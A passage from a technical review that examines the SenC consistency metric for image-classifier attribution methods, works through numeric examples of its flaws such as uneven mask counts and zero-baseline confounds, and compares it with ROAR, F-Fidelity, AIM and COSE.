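| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | 0.105 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0, 0.3, 0, 0.1) | −0.211 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.738 |

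Feature 1 appears in the first three rows, so its prediction sensitivity is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8. The full prediction map is (1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2). Adding the explanation weights in the same way gives about (1.90, 0.84, 0.00, −0.63). The features rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in both maps, so SenC is 1.

Feature 1 has 1.5 times the prediction sensitivity of feature 4, while in the explanation map feature 4 is below zero. These differences in value don't affect the SenC score, because the last step uses only ranks. The score would be the same for an explainer whose map reacted ten times as strongly to feature 1, provided the order stayed the same.

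If we reverse the explainer's weights so that it returns (0.1x₁, 0.2x₂, 0.3x₃, 0.4x₄), the model and its prediction map stay the same, but the explanation map becomes about (−0.63, 0.00, 0.84, 1.90), because the order of the attributions now depends mostly on feature 4. This explainer misrepresents the model, and its SenC is −1, the worst possible score.

SenC fails to detect a different kind of error, as with the mirrored maps described earlier. Suppose an explainer calculates the correct attributions but attaches them to the wrong features, returning (0.1x₄, 0.2x₃, 0.3x₂, 0.4x₁). For the original input, its map is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the same map that the explainer with reversed weights returns. But when a mask removes feature 1, the largest number in this map disappears, just as it does in the correct one. All six explanation weights therefore match those in the table, and SenC is 1,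 the opposite of the score for the explainer with reversed weights.

This limits how far SenC can test sufficiency. Tan's dissertation treats a feature's effect on the explanation as a way to confirm that the feature receives a high attribution. The two usually occur together for explainers such as input times gradient, where removing a feature also removes its attribution. In general, though, a feature can affect the explanation without receiving a high attribution itself.

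### Top-1 and Top-3 agreement

Since Spearman correlation gives the order of background regions as much weight as the order of important ones, Tan adds a score that considers only the K features with the highest values in each map:

TA_K = |Top_K(S_expl) ∩ Top_K(S_pred)| / K

The numerator is the number of features in both top groups. Top-1 agreement for a single image is 0 or 1, and Top-3 agreement is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

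Suppose one sensitivity map ranks the crow's head first, followed by the wing, the branch and the sky, and the other map gives the same ranking with two regions swapped. SenC is 0.8 whether the swap is between head and wing or between branch and sky. Swapping head and wing gives a Top-1 agreement of 0 and a Top-3 agreement of 1, while swapping branch and sky gives a Top-1 agreement of 1 and a Top-3 agreement of 2/3. Neither Top-K score is always stricter than the other or than SenC, but together they show whether the maps disagree about the most important regions.

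With so few regions, even a poor explainer can score well on Top-3 agreement. The explainer with reversed weights in the four-feature example has a SenC of −1 but still gets 2/3, because any two sets of three features chosen from four share at least two. The expected Top-K agreement between two random orders of m features is K/m. For sixteen superpixels, that is about 6% for Top-1 and 19% for Top-3. With twenty superpixels, two random sets of three share at least one about 40% of the time, so a single shared superpixel is weak evidence in an explainer's favor.

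Chance also affects SenC. The Spearman correlation between two unrelated orders of sixteen features has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. A SenC of 0.3 on one photograph could therefore easily be luck, but an average of 0.3 over a thousand photographs could not, as long as the errors on different photographs are independent and are not all in the same direction.

### Masking the network instead of the image

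Tan applies the same idea to the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The input stays the same, and the masks set some of the network's weights to zero. If removing a group of weights changes the prediction a lot, it should also change the explanation a lot.

Networks have far too many weights to mask individually, so the method groups them. In a convolutional layer, each group contains all the weights that produce one output channel, or feature map. Grouping by input channel would fail for black-and-white images such as MNIST digits, because the first layer has only one input channel and there would be nothing to rank. In a fully connected layer, each group contains all the weights leading out of one input. If these weights were grouped by output instead, a mask in the last layer could delete the output for the class under examination, leaving gradient-based explainers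 with no gradient. The method does not mask biases.

The procedure treats one layer at a time:

- It draws random masks over the channel groups of that layer and leaves every other layer intact.
- For each mask it runs the altered network on the unaltered input, and records the change in confidence and the Spearman correlation between the old and new attribution maps.
- It adds up the weighted masks, which gives each channel a prediction sensitivity and an explanation sensitivity, and correlates the two lists.

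For a network with L layers under test, the overall score is the average

SenC_param = (1/L) Σ ρ( S_expl of layer l, S_pred of layer l )

The first convolutional layer in the simple network that Tan trained on MNIST has 16 output channels, so the layer's score compares two rankings of 16 items. A layer with hundreds of channels gets no more weight in the average, though ranking its channels reliably takes many more masks.

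For the linear model with four features, the two versions of SenC coincide when the explainer is input times gradient, because setting the weight 0.4 to zero changes the output and the map in the same way as setting x₁ to zero. The two versions can differ for other explainers even on this model, since the plain gradient changes when a weight is set to zero but not when an input is. In a deep network, they also measure different things. A channel that detects curved edges may contribute to the head, the wing and the branch at once, so a high score for its layer does not show whether the explainer reacts to the right part of the photograph.

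Masking weights requires access to the network, which fits poorly with the description of SenC as a black-box metric. Tan acknowledges this but still calls the method a "black box in a broad sense", because the focus remains on how inputs relate to outputs. The label is partly justified, since the calculation never uses the values of the weights or the activations inside the network. It treats each altered network as a new black box and compares the results.

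However, only the version that masks images is black-box by the usual definition, which Petsiuk and colleagues also apply to RISE. Someone who can reach a network only through an online service can mask images and compute SenC for any explainer that also works through that service, but cannot delete a channel or even find out how many the network has.

Unlike a strict black-box score, the parameter version also depends on how a network is built. Suppose an engineer replaces one channel with two identical copies and halves the weights from each copy to the next layer. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. But a mask that removes one copy now removes only half of the channel's contribution, so the ranking of the channels can change, and the score with it. The parameter version may still be useful to a developer who wants to know whether an explainer responds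 to the same channels as the prediction, but its scores for two differently built networks are hard to compare.

### What the printed algorithm leaves open

Anyone reproducing SenC has to resolve several discrepancies between Tan's formulas and step-by-step algorithms. The last line of the image algorithm sums a correlation for every mask, while the formula correlates the two finished maps once. The formula must be the intended version, because the published scores are ordinary correlations, while a sum over 5,000 masks could reach 5,000.

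The line that scores the explanations is also missing a bracket. If the bracket belongs after the masked image's attribution map, the correlation weights the mask, as in the formula for S_expl. If it belongs at the end of the line, the algorithm multiplies the new attribution map by the mask, then adds a single number to every feature's total. All features would end up with the same total and could not be ranked, so the formula again gives the sensible reading.

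The algorithm for parameters omits the brackets that the formula in the text puts around 1 − ΔPᵢ in the prediction weight. As written, it computes 1 − ΔPᵢ · Mᵢ(k) instead of (1 − ΔPᵢ) · Mᵢ(k). A group of weights would then gain a full point each time a mask removed it, so the ranking would be biased towards groups that the masks happened to remove more often.

It is harder to infer which class the new map should explain, because the algorithm writes the explainer as a function of only the network and the image. If masking a picture of a crow makes the network score "cat" above "bird", the new map could explain either score. Explaining "cat" would change the map for a reason that has little to do with how the explainer treats the evidence for "bird", so keeping the original class seems better.

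The algorithm also gives the sensitivity maps one entry per pixel, whereas the formulas have one entry per feature. Ranking pixels would make an 80-pixel superpixel count twice as much as a 40-pixel one. The formulas and the Top-K scores both refer to features, which suggests that the maps should have one entry per superpixel.

The dissertation reprints the formulas and algorithms without correcting these discrepancies. It lists four public code repositories, but all of them are for other chapters, so they cannot be used to check what the SenC experiments computed.

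### How uneven masks can raise the score

The printed algorithm for SenC adds up weights without dividing by the number of masks that kept each feature. Random masks keep some features more often than others, so those features collect more weight in both maps. The analysis in this part is original, except for results attributed to named works.

Some sampling error is unavoidable with random masks. For *RELAX*, Wickstrøm and colleagues proved that

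N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

masks are enough to estimate a pixel's average weight to within t, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when similarities lie between 0 and 1. Dividing SenC's totals by the number of masks gives averages of the same kind. With SenC's 5,000 masks per image, the formula guarantees an error below about 0.023 with 99% probability for any one entry of the prediction map. Spearman correlations range from −1 to 1, which doubles the guaranteed limit for the explanation map to about 0.046. Since the masks remove 80% of the features, a typical entry cannot average much above 0.2, so these limits are not negligible. They are worst-case figures, however, and typical errors are smaller.

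The algorithm draws one mask in each round and uses it for both maps, so such errors are not independent in the two maps. Independent errors would add noise to the rankings and tend to pull SenC towards zero. With 5,000 masks and a 20% chance of keeping each feature, a feature appears in 1,000 masks on average, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 28. One superpixel may appear 1,030 times and another 970 times. The first has an advantage in both rankings, whatever it contains, as long as the average weights are positive.

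The four-feature example avoided this problem because its six masks kept every feature exactly three times. A model with equally important features, f = 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), and an explainer that always returns the map (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) isolate the effect. If three of six randomly drawn masks keep features 1 and 2, and the other three keep 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3, then features 1 to 4 are kept 5, 4, 2 and 1 times, respectively.

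Every masked input has an output of 0.5, so every prediction weight is 0.5 and the prediction map is (2.5, 2, 1, 0.5). The explainer's map never changes, so every explanation weight is 1 and the explanation map is (5, 4, 2, 1). SenC and both Top-K scores are therefore 1, even though no feature affects the model's output more than another and the explainer's map doesn't depend on the input. Any set of draws with uneven counts would give the same SenC, because both maps are proportional to how often each feature appeared.

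The effect is weaker on real images because their features differ in importance. For an explainer that never changes its map, the explanation map still contains only the counts, but the prediction map also contains the real differences in importance. Suppose the average prediction weight is 0.5. Uneven counts then shift the totals by about 0.5 × 28 = 14. If the features' true average weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, real differences shift the totals by about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the correlation between the two maps is roughly 14/√(14² + 10²), or 0.8. The correlation falls to about 0.3 if the standard deviation is 0.05, and to about 0.1 if it is 0.1. These estimates leave out the smaller sampling error in the average weights.

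The effect is therefore strongest when masking makes little difference to which features preserve the prediction. It also depends on the explainer. If an explainer's maps stay similar under masking, its average explanation weight is high, and uneven counts strongly influence its explanation map. If the maps change so much that the similarities average zero, the counts have no systematic influence, and if the average were negative, they would lower the score. SenC as printed can thus favour explainers that react too little, which is one of the faults it should detect. Averaging over many images does not help, because the shared counts raise a stable explainer's score on every image.

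The size of the effect on the published scores is uncertain. Uneven counts cannot have produced high scores in every case, because some averages are close to zero, such as 0.052 for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. An inflation of 0.1 would still matter when comparing two explainers whose scores differ by 0.1 or less.

It is also unclear whether the experiments used the same masks for both maps, though on balance the text suggests they did. In the prose, Tan describes generating "an equivalent number of masks" for the explanations, which could mean a second, separate set. But the algorithm uses the same mask for both maps, and the paper's overview of the method describes scoring each mask by the change in prediction and by the similarity of explanations.

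The random baseline in the experiments might not reveal the problem. Tan generates a meaningless explanation for each image and expects its average SenC to be zero. If the procedure creates a new random map for every masked copy, the similarities average about zero and uneven counts have no systematic effect. If it reuses one random map for all copies of an image, the expected score is above zero when the masks are shared. A fixed map would be a more revealing control than a fresh random one because it would show how high a score the masks alone can produce.

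Dividing each total by the number of masks that kept the feature removes the effect:

A(k) = Σ wᵢ · Mᵢ(k) / Σ Mᵢ(k)

Here wᵢ is either the prediction weight or the explanation weight. In the example with equal features, the prediction map becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the explanation map becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). The values within each map are all equal, so the correlation is undefined, and the explainer that ignores its input no longer gets a perfect score.

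This division is also closer to what RISE is supposed to estimate. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that if the masks contain only ones and zeros, a feature's value in RISE equals the average prediction over the masks that include it. In practice, Petsiuk and colleagues divide by the expected number of appearances, which in SenC would be 1,000 for every superpixel. Copying that step would not correct SenC, because dividing all totals by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The correction requires the actual count for each feature. Wickstrøm and colleagues divide by this count in one theoretical interpretation of *RELAX*, though their main formula divides by the total number of masks.

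The two maps still share a smaller error after the division. By chance, one patch of sky may appear together with the crow's head more often than another patch does. If the head influences both the prediction and the explanation, that patch's average weight rises in both maps. Using a separate set of masks for each map would prevent these coincidences from raising the correlation. This would add only a modest amount of computation, since the explainer would still run once per mask and only the network would have to classify a second set of images.

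Repeating the whole calculation with fresh masks would show how much a ranking depends on which masks were drawn. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, similarly run a randomised explainer of representations ten times, mark each pixel as important or unimportant in each run, and use the results to estimate how certain its importance is. Ten runs of SenC on one photograph would separate superpixels that keep their rank in both maps from those whose rank changes with the masks.

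## What the SenC experiments found and how masking affects them

Tan tested SenC on three image collections, with a separate network for each. A small network with four trainable layers classified MNIST digits with 98.5% accuracy. ResNet-18 reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones, reached 97.7% on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has photographs of 43 types of sign.

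The experiments compared six explainers (the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM and DeepLift) with a baseline of random maps. For each dataset, Tan drew 1,000 test images at random and 5,000 masks per image. The masking rate was 0.8, so a typical mask removed four fifths of the superpixels. Each digit image was divided into 15 superpixels and each CIFAR-10 photograph into 20.

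### Scores on digits, photographs and traffic signs

On MNIST, every explainer except Grad-CAM had an average SenC score above 0.6. Grad-CAM's scores varied more from digit to digit, with a variance of 0.13. The other five explainers matched the network on the most sensitive superpixel for about 80% of digits, compared with 7% by chance. They matched on all three of the most sensitive superpixels for more than 20% of digits, compared with about 1 in 455 by chance.

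The scores fell sharply on CIFAR-10. LRP went from 0.609 to −0.012, and its Top-1 agreement dropped from nearly 80% to the level of the random maps. Grad-CAM averaged 0.052. DeepLift had the highest average, 0.351, and on more than 40% of photographs at least two of its top three superpixels matched the network's, compared with about 5% by chance. Its average therefore reflects real but far from complete agreement about the important regions.

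The results on traffic signs resembled those on CIFAR-10, except that the plain gradient's score also collapsed. Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift scored highest. In an example with an arrow sign, the prediction and these three explainers were sensitive mainly to the arrow, while LRP was sensitive mostly to the background and the masks hardly changed Grad-CAM's map.

### Masking channels, and the cost of the method

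For the version that masks the network's weights, Tan used only 100 images but 10,000 masks per layer. Scores were much lower. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.32, Guided Backpropagation 0.29 and Grad-CAM 0.14, with the others between 0.2 and 0.3. Convolutional layers scored far higher than fully connected ones for every explainer. Tan suggests this is because convolutional channels work fairly independently, while neurons in a fully connected layer are so densely linked that masking some disrupts the rest.

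On CIFAR-10, average consistency was lower than on MNIST by 0.25 for Integrated Gradients, 0.27 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. Subtracting these drops from the MNIST averages leaves about 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. Tan describes the consistency of Integrated Gradients as still relatively high, which is true only in comparison with the other explainers. DeepLift stayed above 0.1. The drops are hard to interpret because the MNIST average covers every layer of the network, while the CIFAR-10 average covers only some layers of ResNet-18. In ResNet-18's first convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift were still clearly ahead of the rest. They also led in the first layers of the traffic-sign network, where the plain gradient, LRP and Grad-CAM did no better than random maps.

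The 100 images are weaker evidence than they seem because all the digits pass through the same 16 channels in the first layer, whereas each photograph has its own superpixels. If the same few channels happen to dominate both the predictions and the maps, they will do so for many images, and a chance match between the two rankings will recur instead of averaging out.

SenC is slow. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the image version took 12 seconds for the MNIST network, 46 for ResNet-18 and 100 for MobileNetV3. Masking weights took 36, 187 and 503 seconds per layer. Judging by the number of masks, these times are probably for one image and one explainer. If so, 1,000 traffic signs at 100 seconds each would take nearly 28 hours per explainer, or about a week for all six. Using fewer superpixels would allow fewer masks but, as Tan acknowledges, would also make the evaluation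 less precise.

### The ImageNet test and its 21 raters

Tan also tested a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, on ten of ImageNet's thousand categories. Tan left out LRP because its basic form does not work with this network. Tan then showed 21 people the original images and the attribution maps, and asked them to rate each map from 0 (barely any information) to 10 (the rater fully understands the basis of the prediction).

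Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM had relatively high SenC scores and high ratings. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLift did poorly on both. Tan concludes that SenC agrees to some extent with human intuition. But the comparison covers only five explainers, and the top two on one measure would also be the top two on an unrelated measure one time in ten by chance.

The SenC scores are more informative because they reverse part of the earlier ranking. DeepLift went from the best explainer on CIFAR-10 to among the worst here, while Grad-CAM went from close to random to among the best, and also did well under COSE. A SenC ranking from one network is therefore a poor guide to which explainer to use on another. Image size may partly explain Grad-CAM's improvement. For a 32×32-pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 is a grid of 4×4 cells at most, too coarse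 to distinguish 20 superpixels, while a vision transformer typically has a 14×14 grid of patches. However, the network, the photographs and the image size all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

The ratings measure plausibility and cannot confirm that a map is correct. The raters did not know how the transformer reached its prediction, so a wrong map that outlined the object could easily get a higher rating than a correct map of the background. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to human-made reference explanations in *F-Fidelity*. Legibility may also have influenced the ratings, since a smooth blob from Grad-CAM is easier to read than the speckled map of a plain gradient. Neither SenC nor the ratings have been shown to track correctness, so their agreement does not establish that either does.

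### How much one score can bear

The calculations in this paragraph are this report's own. As with sixteen features, chance alone can produce a moderate score on a single photograph. For 20 superpixels, the scores of unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, so about 95% of them would fall between −0.45 and 0.45. DeepLift's average of 0.351 is within this range.

The average over 1,000 photographs is far more precise, with a standard error of about 0.23/√1,000, or 0.007. Grad-CAM's 0.052 is about seven standard errors above zero, and LRP's −0.012 is less than two below it. Grad-CAM's score is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a systematic error, such as the one from uneven mask counts, could account for all of it. The score is also too low to be useful in practice.

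The small standard error applies only to one trained network. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, might rely on other features, and the explainers' scores might then differ. To generalise about ResNet-18, a researcher would have to train several copies and measure how much the scores vary between them.

### What a network does with a masked image

With a masking rate of 0.8, a typical CIFAR-10 mask leaves four superpixels visible and blacks out sixteen. On such an out-of-distribution input, the network's confidence may fall because the mask removed the crow's head, or because large black areas with hard edges resemble something else. Tan lists this among the limitations that may make SenC less reliable.

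Zheng and colleagues measured how much masking reduces a network's accuracy. A small ResNet correctly classified 73% of the photographs in CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. Its accuracy fell to 57% with 5% of the input set to zero, and to 42% with 10%. A vision transformer's accuracy fell less, from 50% to 40%. A text classifier lost less than 3 percentage points when 10% of its input words were blank. These figures don't transfer directly to SenC, because scattered black pixels may disturb a network more than the same area in solid blocks, but SenC also removes eight times as much of the image.

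If confidence collapses under almost every mask, the prediction map becomes meaningless. Suppose the network gives the crow a confidence of 0.95 on the full photograph and about 0.1 under most masks, whichever regions they keep. Nearly every mask then has a weight of about 0.15, and small chance differences determine the order of the superpixels. Every explainer is compared with the same distorted reference ranking, so a low score may be due to the masks rather than the explainer.

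*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) isolated this problem in a network whose correct attributions are known. The researchers set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and picks the most common colour. They did not train it, because training does not guarantee which features a network uses. In one example, a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring half of the objects it was meant to use.

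One version of the hand-built network ignored any colour outside its list. In the other, an unfamiliar colour switched on extra channels with random connections to the counting stage, to imitate how unpredictably a trained network responds to unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues checked whether three fidelity measures ranked explainers in the same order as the known attributions did. The unpredictable response lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion, from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Sensitivity-n.

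So insertion became useless as a guide, while Sensitivity-n remained fairly good. The experiment did not include a consistency metric, and its network counted colours, which is a simpler task than recognising crows. But SenC's prediction map also comes from measuring how the output changes when pixels are replaced, and its formula does not separate the effect of the missing feature from the effect of the unfamiliar picture.

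### Retraining the network on masked images

One remedy is to train the network on masked images. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the features that an explainer ranks highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy is evidence that the explainer identified important features. However, the new network can also learn from unintended clues in the masked images.

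The shape of the hole is one such clue. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explainer marks the object, ROAR blacks it out, and the new network learns to read the answer from the position of the black patch. Accuracy stays high and the good explainer gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

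I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask. The left side is all the information about the class that the new network can learn. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information from the mask alone. The third can offset the second, but it is zero when the mask can be determined from the image, as with black patches. Rong and colleagues therefore fill each hole with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole hard to detect. They found that with this method, skipping the retraining changes the results little and saves up to 99% of the computation.

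SenC avoids this leak because it draws its masks at random, without using the attribution map. The masks' shape therefore contains no information about the class and cannot help or harm one explainer more than another. However, the masked images are still unfamiliar to the model.

Cai and colleagues found that features with negative attributions give the network that ROAR trains a second clue to the class, which explains why many respected explainers had scored no better than random on ROAR. Black plumage, for example, is some evidence for "crow" but may be stronger evidence for "raven". If so, it lowers the original network's probability for "crow" and gets a negative attribution. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so the plumage remains and the new network learns to recognise crows by it.

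The researchers' alternative to ROAR keeps the highest-ranked features and removes the rest, so a good explainer leads to high accuracy. They compared the two procedures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of small photographs, with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random rankings, and their order changed from one network to the next. When the researchers kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time. They also reduced the computation by adjusting only the network's final layer on a tenth of the training data.

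On ImageNet, however, Integrated Gradients did well with ResNet-50 but almost no better than random with Swin, a vision transformer. The summary score, based on the accuracy gap between keeping and removing the top features, was 21.5 for ResNet-50 and 3.3 for Swin. One possible cause is cancellation. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients moves both inputs together, so the output stays at 0 and both attributions are 0, even though changing either input alone would change the output. Averaging over noisy paths raised the score for Swin to 30. Tan's result for Integrated Gradients on a vision transformer was much better, so whether this explainer looks good or useless can depend on the choice of metric or transformer.

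### Fine-tuning once, and replacing pixels with adversarial values

Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity method first trains a copy of the network further on images with a random 10% of the input removed. The copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 then stays at 73% when that much is missing. To score an explainer, the method removes a random sample of the explainer's top-ranked features, but never more than the 10% used in training. The copy needs to be trained only once for all explainers. The whole evaluation took 4,026 seconds for two explainers, compared with 7,378 for ROAR.

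To test F-Fidelity, the researchers mixed 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% random noise into attribution maps, which gave six explainers in a known order of quality. They then checked whether each metric recovered this order after removing top-ranked features from CIFAR-100 images. With signs flipped so that 1 means the correct order, F-Fidelity scored 0.60 for Grad-CAM maps. Plain removal scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, so both ranked the noisiest maps near the top. Plain removal probably did so because noise scatters the black pixels across the whole image, which disrupts the unadapted network's predictions more than one solid hole does. On a reduced version of ImageNet, F-Fidelity recovered the order perfectly. For text, plain removal worked nearly as well as F-Fidelity, as expected given that the text classifier tolerates missing words.

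Someone could adapt a copy of the network for SenC in the same way. However, in the F-Fidelity experiments, training on heavier masks made the copy more robust but also made its predictions agree less with the original network's. SenC would need a copy that can handle 80% masking, and the score would then describe how the explainer behaves on that copy rather than on the network the user wants to know about.

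Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, leave the network unchanged and instead change the values that replace removed features. They compute an adversarial version of each input, with small changes chosen to raise the network's error, and copy values from it into the features they want to remove, so there are no black patches. They compared this with zeroing and with interpolation from neighbouring values, using images, audio and electroencephalograms (EEG, recordings of electrical activity in the brain).

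One check uses random attributions. Removing the top-ranked features first should then reduce accuracy as much as removing the bottom-ranked features first, so any gap between the two is bias from the masking method. The table gives the average gap, on a scale where a good explainer might reach 0.5.

| Features removed | Zeroing | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of images | −0.001 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
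| Audio waveform | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio spectrogram | 0.002 | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| EEG channels | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| EEG time windows | 0.126 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| EEG frequencies | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

So zeroing passes this check for images, and the bias appears in EEG recordings. But zeroing had other problems with images. Hsieh and colleagues ranked the explainers twice, once by removing the top features first and once by removing the bottom features first. The two rankings should agree, but with zeroing their correlation was negative for six of the nine combinations of dataset and network, including all three on ImageNet. With adversarial values, it was between 0.48 and 0.70. Zeroing also reduced accuracy as much when it removed random parts of the image (0.763) as when it removed the parts Grad-CAM ranked highest (0.762). With adversarial values, the figures were 0.527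 for random removal and 0.724 for Grad-CAM.

The adversarial method might have its own bias towards explainers that use gradients, because its replacement values come from the network's gradients. A tester with only black-box access cannot compute these values. The study shows that the top-ranked explainer depends on which replacement values are used. For EEG channels, Integrated Gradients ranks first with both zeroing and interpolation, but near the bottom with adversarial values.

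### When zero is both the mask and the baseline

SenC removes a superpixel by setting its pixels to zero. If Integrated Gradients also uses a baseline of zero, every removed pixel gets an attribution of zero. The same holds for input times gradient and normally for DeepLift. Tan used Captum, a software library in which zero is the default baseline for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, and mentions no other choice. The plain gradient has no baseline, and a pixel set to zero can keep a large gradient. Masking therefore changes some explainers' maps whatever the network does, and SenC gives better scores to maps that change.

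Two small original calculations show the effect this can have. The first uses the earlier linear model with four features and its six masks, for which input times gradient had a SenC of 1. The plain gradient ranks the features in the same, correct order, but it never changes, so all four features tie in the explanation map and SenC is undefined.

In the second example, the explainer ignores the network and returns the image itself as the attribution map. The model is f = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ and the input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where the last two features are black. The same six masks give the prediction map (2.6, 1.8, 1.4, 1.4). If the correlation with an all-zero map counts as 0, the explanation map is about (2.15, 2.15, 1.15, 1.15) and SenC is 0.94. The score is almost perfect because the bright features are the ones that affect the prediction. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, so this may account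 for part of the high scores there.

The EEG results from Hsieh and colleagues fit the same pattern, although they come from a fidelity measure. When the researchers zeroed EEG channels, the gap between removing top and bottom features was 0.50 for Integrated Gradients and 0.49 for input times gradient, but only 0.15 for the plain gradient. When they used adversarial values instead of zeros, the gaps were 0.010, 0.008 and 0.002 respectively, and the first two methods' advantage almost disappeared. For EEG frequencies, however, the plain gradient beat both under zeroing, so a shared zero baseline does not always decide the result.

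The confound did not determine Tan's results either. DeepLift did poorly on the vision transformer, and LRP, which in its basic form also gives zero pixels no attribution, scored −0.012 on CIFAR-10. The confound may have helped Integrated Gradients and DeepLift rank highest on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but Guided Backpropagation also did well on both datasets without it.

Cai and colleagues hold that an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline, so they would not call the shared zero a confound. In their view, a test that fills the masked regions with another value measures something different from what the explainer computed. *AttributionLab* supports them to a degree. When Zhang and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients a black baseline in a world where the true background was a very dark grey, it failed their test, and with the right grey it passed. But Cai and colleagues also judged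 their own procedures partly by whether Integrated Gradients ranked first, as theory led them to expect, and an explainer that shares its baseline with the test has an advantage in that ranking. To check for this advantage in SenC, one could repeat the experiment with a different fill, such as the average colour, and then with the explainers' baselines changed to match. If DeepLift leads only when the fill and baseline are the same, its lead reflects the shared value more than the network.

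### Choosing the masking rate

The masking rate determines how much evidence the network has left. With independent random masks at a rate of 0.8, the crow's head and wing are both missing from 64% of the masked images and both visible in only 4%. At a rate of 0.2, these figures are reversed. If the network can recognise a crow from either the head or the wing, light masking rarely removes both, so the prediction hardly changes. Heavy masking shows how each part affects the prediction without the other, but the masked images look nothing like photographs.

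Measurements with the plain gradient at masking rates from 10% to 90% suggest that the rate affects the results, although Tan states that an appropriate rate will not change them significantly. On MNIST, scores were best at rates between 20% and 60%, since heavier masks can hide the digit completely and lighter ones barely affect it. For ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3, low rates gave scores as good as or better than medium and high ones. The main experiments used a rate of 80%, which is above the best range for MNIST and far from the low rates that worked well for the two larger networks.

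A higher score is not necessarily a more accurate one, though. At low rates, most maps stay close to the original and every mask has a weight near 1, so uneven mask counts can push up the score of an explainer that hardly reacts. The highest SenC therefore can't be used to choose the rate, and the network's accuracy is a better guide. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several masking ratios before choosing a fidelity measure, and the same check would suit SenC. If accuracy at a rate of 0.8 is close to guessing, the prediction map at that rate is mostly noise. If accuracy hasn't moved at 0.1, the masks are too light to show which features matter. Between these limits, leading at every rate is much stronger evidence for an explainer than leading only at 0.8.

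## Tests of whether the explanation changes when the predicted class changes

SenC measures how much the network's confidence changes, while other tests use only the predicted class. In these tests, the attribution map should stay the same if an altered photograph of a crow still gets the label "crow", and it should change if the label becomes "raven". Either requirement alone is easy to satisfy. An explainer that always returns the same map always satisfies the first, and one that draws a new random map each time almost always satisfies the second.

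### How COSE works

Most tests that alter images, including SenC with its masks, produce inputs unlike the training data. Daroya and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to justify any expectation about how the map should behave. COSE therefore uses 13 ordinary changes to photographs, and the researchers trained their networks on images changed in the same ways.

Eight of the changes, such as those to brightness, contrast and blur, alter how the picture looks without moving anything in it. For these, COSE directly compares the maps from before and after the change. The other five move the contents: two flips, two shifts and a rotation of up to 135 degrees. If a flip moves the crow's head from left to right, a correct map has to move with it. COSE therefore computes the map for the flipped photograph, flips that map back and compares it with the original map. A rotation pushes the corners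 of the picture out of the frame, so even a correct explainer may not get a perfect match.

COSE uses SSIM to measure the similarity of two maps and calculates two averages:

K = average SSIM over pairs with the same predicted class

C = average of (1 − SSIM) over pairs with different predicted classes

Daroya and colleagues call these consistency and sensitivity, but K (for keeping the map) and C (for changing it) avoid confusion with the other meanings of those words. The final score is their harmonic mean:

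COSE = 2KC / (K + C)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. With K = 0.9 and C = 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but COSE is 0.18.

Class changes also come from checkpoints, which are copies of each network that the researchers saved during training. If a checkpoint classifies a photograph differently from the finished network, the difference between their two maps counts towards C. Developers would encounter checkpoints in practice, unlike the networks with scrambled weights used in other tests. Daroya and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict how a map should respond to scrambling.

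### Which explainers scored highest

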